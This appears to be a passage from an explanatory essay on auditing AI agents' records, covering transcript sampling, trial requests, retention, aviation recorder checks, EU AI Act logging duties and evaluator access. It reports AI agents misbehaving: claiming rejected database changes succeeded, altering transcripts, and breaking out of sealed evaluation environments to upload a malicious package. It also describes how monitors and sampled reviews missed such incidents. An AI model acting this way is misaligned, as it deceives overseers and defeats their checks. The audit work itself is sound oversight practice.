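| 60 transcripts that report a change | The change in the database | 58 | Two false records |
| 60 changes in the database's log | The transcript | 51 | Nine missing records |

In the two false records, the database had rejected the change, but the agent wrote that it had gone through. Vouching can find errors like these, and it could also expose transcripts that an agent has altered, as some of OpenAI's agents did. But it cannot find a missing transcript, even if the auditor draws 6,000 instead of 60, because the auditor can draw only transcripts that exist. METR used tracing when it took messages from the agents' board at OpenAI and looked for the transcripts behind them.

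The auditor should fix the sample size and the pass mark before drawing the sample. Suppose the supplier wants to be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of changes lack a transcript. The auditor can draw 59 changes and allow no missing transcripts, draw 93 and allow one, or draw 124 and allow two. If the auditor instead starts with 59 and extends the sample to 93 whenever exactly one transcript is missing, a store that loses 5 percent of its transcripts will pass about 7.5 percent of the time instead of 5.

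The sample also needs old records. If the supplier has promised to keep transcripts for six months but a forgotten rule deletes them after 90 days, a sample from last month will still have all its transcripts. Checking twenty changes from five months ago would show that their transcripts are gone.

### A trial request

Someone outside the logging team should write the test requests, worded as a real requester would word them. A regulator, for example, will usually know a customer's name and a rough date but seldom a session number. Before sending each request, the auditor lists the records that should exist, using sources other than the store under test. The staff who receive the request shouldn't know what is on the list or that the request is a test.

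The auditor can then calculate two scores:

Completeness = correct records produced ÷ records that should exist

Correctness = correct records produced ÷ all records produced

The auditor measures recall, the share of relevant records that were produced, and precision, the share of produced records that are relevant. The auditor also notes how long each request took. Finally, a colleague repeats the request without help from the employee who did most of the work, to see how much the organisation depends on that person.

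The supplier's results might look like this:

| Request | Records that should exist | Correct records produced | Wrong records produced | Time | Time without the usual engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change to bank details last week | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| One change to bank details five months ago | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 hours | Gave up |
| Every run since January in which the agent opened an attachment | 310 | 255 | 7 | 3 days | Gave up |
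| The model provider's record of one call 40 days ago | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 days | 9 days |
| A change that never happened | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The four records for a change are the transcript, the clerk's approval, the monitor's verdict and the database entry. The 90-day rule had deleted the transcript and the verdict for the change five months ago. The approval was in an old ticketing system that only one engineer knew how to search, so the colleague gave up. The supplier can fix the search problem by having the engineer write down the steps and giving the next request to somebody else.

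The request for every run with an attachment scored 97 percent for correctness but 82 percent for completeness. The auditor knew from the mail server's log that there were 310 such runs. Without that log, the 255 correct transcripts would have looked complete. The staff had searched on a field that a software update renamed in April, so they missed runs from before the change.

Testers can ask for records of a change that never happened. "We found nothing" is a common answer in real audits, and it can mean that there was no event or that the record is lost. A good reply lists the stores, dates and search terms that staff used, so that an auditor can repeat the search, rather than just saying there is no record.

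Averaging the scores would be a mistake. Across all five requests, the supplier produced 261 of 319 records, or 82 percent, but that figure comes almost entirely from one large request and hides the provider's failure to produce its record. The trial took about four working days of staff time, not counting the repeats and the wait for the provider.

### The set that Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic's search for break-ins during its cybersecurity evaluations was a real request for every record that fits a description, the third kind in the table. It began on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found three incidents. Scored like a trial request, the search was very fast but incomplete. It found three of the four incidents now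 known and six of the seven runs in which they happened, but missed a run from January that was in storage the whole time.

Anthropic had searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. But the incidents happened because it and its evaluation partner, Irregular, were wrong about which environments had internet access. A list of runs based on what staff believe about internet access could easily leave out the runs where they are mistaken.

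Anthropic attributes the miss to the number of transcripts and its wish to disclose the incidents quickly, which led it to rely on an agentic search. It had good reason to hurry, because the two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins. A company in that position should probably publish what it has, as Anthropic did, and explain how it chose the records it searched so that others can ask about the rest.

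#### Checking the records a search rejected

The second search covered 481 million transcripts, but Claude reviewed only those that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access. Only the scan examined the other transcripts, about 472 million.

Lawyers who search large document collections check for this with an elusion test. They draw a random sample from the documents the search rejected and count how many it should have kept. If Anthropic read a random sample of 3,000 rejected transcripts and none showed internet access, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence that the scan had wrongly rejected at most 0.1 percent of all the transcripts it rejected. With 472 million rejected transcripts, the scan could still have missed as many as 472,000.

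An elusion test can show whether the scan recognises internet access reasonably well, but it can't rule out another break-in, because a random sample of practical size would be unlikely to include one. The seven known runs make up about one in every 69 million transcripts searched.

Tracing from an outside list would be a stronger test. Irregular built all four of the evaluations involved. If it keeps a list of every run in its environments, Anthropic could match each entry to a transcript. The January run would have been on that list regardless of what anyone believed about internet access. Anthropic could also start from network logs, because a connection leaving a supposedly sealed environment is suspicious no matter what the model wrote about it. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

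Routine reviews had little chance of finding the incidents earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It does not give the sample size. If one run in ten was sampled, the chance of including at least one of the seven runs was about 52 percent. If one in a hundred was sampled, it was about 7 percent. The automated review would also have had to detect the incident in the transcript.

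Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, and to continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. These practices should make another such incident less likely and easier to notice. But the published list doesn't specify how long partners must keep their records, or require them to show they can produce them on request.

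### Yearly readouts of flight recorders

Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades. A plane flies just as well with a broken flight recorder, so pilots may have no reason to notice the fault until investigators open the recorder after a crash. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, therefore requires airlines to inspect the actual recordings. This requirement is in Annex 6 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international flight.

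Before the first flight of the day, the crew or an automatic system checks the flight recorder's built-in self-test. Once a year, the airline must read out the data and examine a complete flight. Regulators can extend the interval to two years for recorders that have proved reliable and monitor themselves. The inspectors convert the data into ordinary units, such as feet of altitude, and judge whether each value is plausible. If even one mandatory measurement is wrong, the recorder counts as unserviceable.

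Under the rules, inspectors should pay particular attention to sensors that serve only the recorder. A pilot will probably notice when a sensor that also feeds the cockpit instruments fails, but nobody in the cockpit sees the output of a sensor that feeds only the recorder. The same applies to AI records. The supplier's clerks use the customer database constantly and would notice a missing account number, but only an investigator is likely to need the text that the agent received. An annual readout should start with fields that only an investigator is likely to need.

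After Air Algérie flight 5017 crashed in Mali in July 2014, investigators found the cockpit voice recording largely unusable because a fault had overlaid voices from different recordings. The recorder had been running and storing sound, so someone would have had to listen to a recording to find the fault, not just check for power and new data.

A working recorder can still lose evidence. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and overwrote the recording of the accident, because it held only the latest two hours of sound. The US Congress has since required recorders that hold 25 hours.

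An AI operator could copy aviation's yearly recorder readout with fairly little effort by taking one complete run from each workload and checking that every required field has a plausible value. But aviation regulators publish a list of the measurements a recorder must store, so an inspector knows when one is missing. Most operators of AI agents would first have to write their own list of required fields.

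### What the law requires and leaves untested

The EU AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty for AI, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Union's *Article 12 Record-keeping* (2024) requires these systems to "technically allow" automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its sale and during use. The European Union's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs* (2024) requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

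*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed much of this. The logging duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
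| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | A deployer (an organisation that uses the system) monitors it and keeps the logs under its control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 73 | The provider reports a serious incident, usually within 15 days of learning of it | August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems apply only from the later dates |

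Many systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit the logging duties for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. The supplier's refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, because changing a customer's bank details is not among the listed uses.

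None of the four articles requires anyone to retrieve a record to check that it exists. Article 12 concerns what a system is able to log, but a system may be able to log without doing so. Anthropic's feedback platforms, for example, were able to record verdicts, but a flag prevented it. A provider could appear to comply for years and discover a gap only when it had 15 days to report an incident. The limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but these deadlines are still a sensible target for the time score in a trial request.

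The amended Act gives the European Commission's AI Office powers it could use to test whether companies can produce their records. It can demand information, inspect premises, copy records and appoint independent auditors. These powers cover only some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The AI Office can also order a company to retain data, but this helps only with records that still exist when the order arrives.

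An incomplete or misleading reply to the AI Office can bring a fine of up to 7.5 million euros or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, so companies have a financial reason to check beforehand whether their replies would be complete.

ISO/IEC 24970, a logging standard that was still a final draft in June 2026, should help operators decide which events to log and how to describe them. Operators would still have to test whether they can retrieve those records from their own storage months later.

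#### What an audit of US agencies found

Since August 2021, the White House budget office has required US federal agencies to collect specific logs and keep most of them searchable for 12 months, then in slower storage for another 18 months. Agencies must also give relevant logs to CISA and the FBI on request. The office defined four levels of progress and gave agencies until August 2023 to reach the highest.

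The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked 23 civilian agencies and reported in December 2023 that 20 of them had missed the deadline. Most of the 20 were still at the lowest level, which the budget office calls "not effective". The agencies' reasons included staff shortages and technical difficulties.

The agencies were dealing with ordinary computer logs, and they had a detailed list of requirements and two years to prepare. Organisations with AI agents have a harder task and vaguer instructions, so they are unlikely to do better unless someone checks. The GAO also measured progress towards collecting and keeping logs, so an agency at the top level could still fail a trial request if nobody there knew how to find a particular record.

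### Records that expire or belong to someone else

The cases so far suggest that people often ask about a record later than its retention period allows for.

| Case | Time from the event to the question | If kept for 30 days | If kept for six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's refund (invented) | Six weeks | Gone | Available |
| The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic found in July | About three months | Gone | Available |
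| Anthropic's fourth incident | Six to eight months | Gone | Gone |

Anthropic staff found the January transcript in August. If the company had kept transcripts for only the AI Act's six-month minimum, it would have deleted this one by the end of July. Three cases, one of them invented, can't establish the right retention period, especially because cases in which the records had already expired are much less likely to come to light, which makes the table look better than it should.

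Organisations usually plan to stop deletion once they learn of an incident, by placing a hold on the relevant records. The hold needs testing too, because it and the deletion program may be in different systems. The auditor can place a hold on five harmless records the day before they are due to expire and check a week later that they still exist. The auditor should also check copies kept by other companies, which may not know about the hold.

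The supplier rents its model, so the model provider may have the only full copy of its inputs and outputs. A 30-day retention period, like the one Anthropic is introducing for customers of its most capable models, would have run out before the refund customer complained. Under a zero-data-retention contract, the provider agrees not to store prompts and answers. A bank or hospital may have good reasons to want that, but if it doesn't keep the records itself, nobody will have them.

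Article 19 similarly covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". A developer that tests its model in a partner's environment may control the transcripts while the partner holds the network logs. The contract between them should therefore specify what each side records, how long it keeps the records, how fast it must produce them and what happens when the contract ends. It should also allow a trial request at least once a year. In the supplier's trial, it took nine days to learn that the provider had already deleted the record.

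### The case for keeping less

Thieves can steal stored transcripts, employees can read them and courts can demand them. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an agent that handles email also collects information about people who never chose to use it. European data protection law, which requires organisations to minimise personal data, takes precedence over Article 19.

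Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, advises companies to log only what Article 12's three purposes require, and to pseudonymise it where possible by replacing names with codes. It also recommends listing the log's exact fields for review in a privacy assessment. This is a cautious reading of a vague article. A company that follows it may well satisfy Article 12 and still lack the full text its agent received. Investigators often need details that no one thought necessary when the system was designed.

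People other than investigators can also end up using retained records. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until late September and covered chats that users had deleted. It did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention contracts, because OpenAI had not stored their conversations.

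These objections are strong against keeping everything for years, but weaker against keeping selected records for longer. Suppose the supplier's agent makes 1,000 runs a week, of which 100 change bank details. If the supplier keeps every transcript for a year, it will hold about 52,000. If it keeps the transcripts of runs that change bank details for a year and deletes the rest after 30 days, it will hold about 9,000 and could still investigate every changed account.

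This plan assumes that the supplier knows in advance which runs will matter. If a clerk used the agent to look up a neighbour's address, the transcript would be gone after 30 days because the run changed nothing. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every run for a year, with the time, user, tools and customer numbers but none of the text. An investigator could then at least learn who looked up the neighbour.

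Pseudonymising also has drawbacks. If the supplier replaces customers' names with codes, staff need the list matching codes to names to answer a request about a particular customer. Someone has to keep that list for as long as the records, and test it. Names also appear in the text of emails, where software will miss some of them. For sensitive transcripts, it may be better to keep the text intact in encrypted storage that two people have to open together, and to log each time they open it. The trial request will show how much time this adds.

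### Disputes over outside access

The owner of a complete, easily found record may still refuse to show it. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 2 September 2026 to complain that the company had not released its logs of the July incidents and had not fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. Anthropic had said in July that it was withholding most transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

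Casar asked two questions that any auditor should ask: which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Casar also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the evaluation environments, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

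Anthropic had assured Casar that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the incidents. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, provides some evidence. Anthropic ran its customer classifiers on the transcripts of the first three incidents, and each classifier flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each transcript. A single flag is enough to end a session, so the assurance looks sound. Anthropic also released the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious package, so outsiders can examine one of the three cases themselves.

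#### What outside evaluators may see and publish

METR's access to AI companies has grown quickly, though from a low base. Its team worked on site for six days without payment to investigate OpenAI's agents, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe a much narrower arrangement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed part of Anthropic's August report for METR, using only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

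An evaluator who sees only a report can check its reasoning but not its facts. If Anthropic's staff had left a workload out of the report because they didn't know about it, Jurkovic and colleagues could not have found it.

In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its employees do. For its investigation of the four incidents, METR also has access to transcripts from outside the period in which they happened. This lets METR draw its own sample instead of checking the records Anthropic has already found. Anthropic's staff may also share confidential information with METR. The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and the two can extend it.

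The terms for publishing have also changed. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Readers then know that evidence is missing and roughly how much it matters, but they still have to trust METR about what it contains.

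The British parliament's business and science committee was not satisfied with that and asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of a related METR report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December because the redacted information is commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

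Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material but pointed out that Anthropic could share it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. This answers much of White's objection, since a few members of parliament reading a document in private are unlikely to speed up a rival laboratory. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since each extra reader adds to the risk.

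Politicians could get some assurance about evaluation records without reading anything secret if they chose the sample and someone else examined it. A committee could pick 59 runs at random from a numbered list, and METR could look for the transcript of each one. The committee would learn only how many transcripts METR found and whether their contents matched the company's account. The list would have to come from a source other than the transcript store, such as Irregular's register of runs, because a list drawn from the store would leave out runs whose transcripts are missing.
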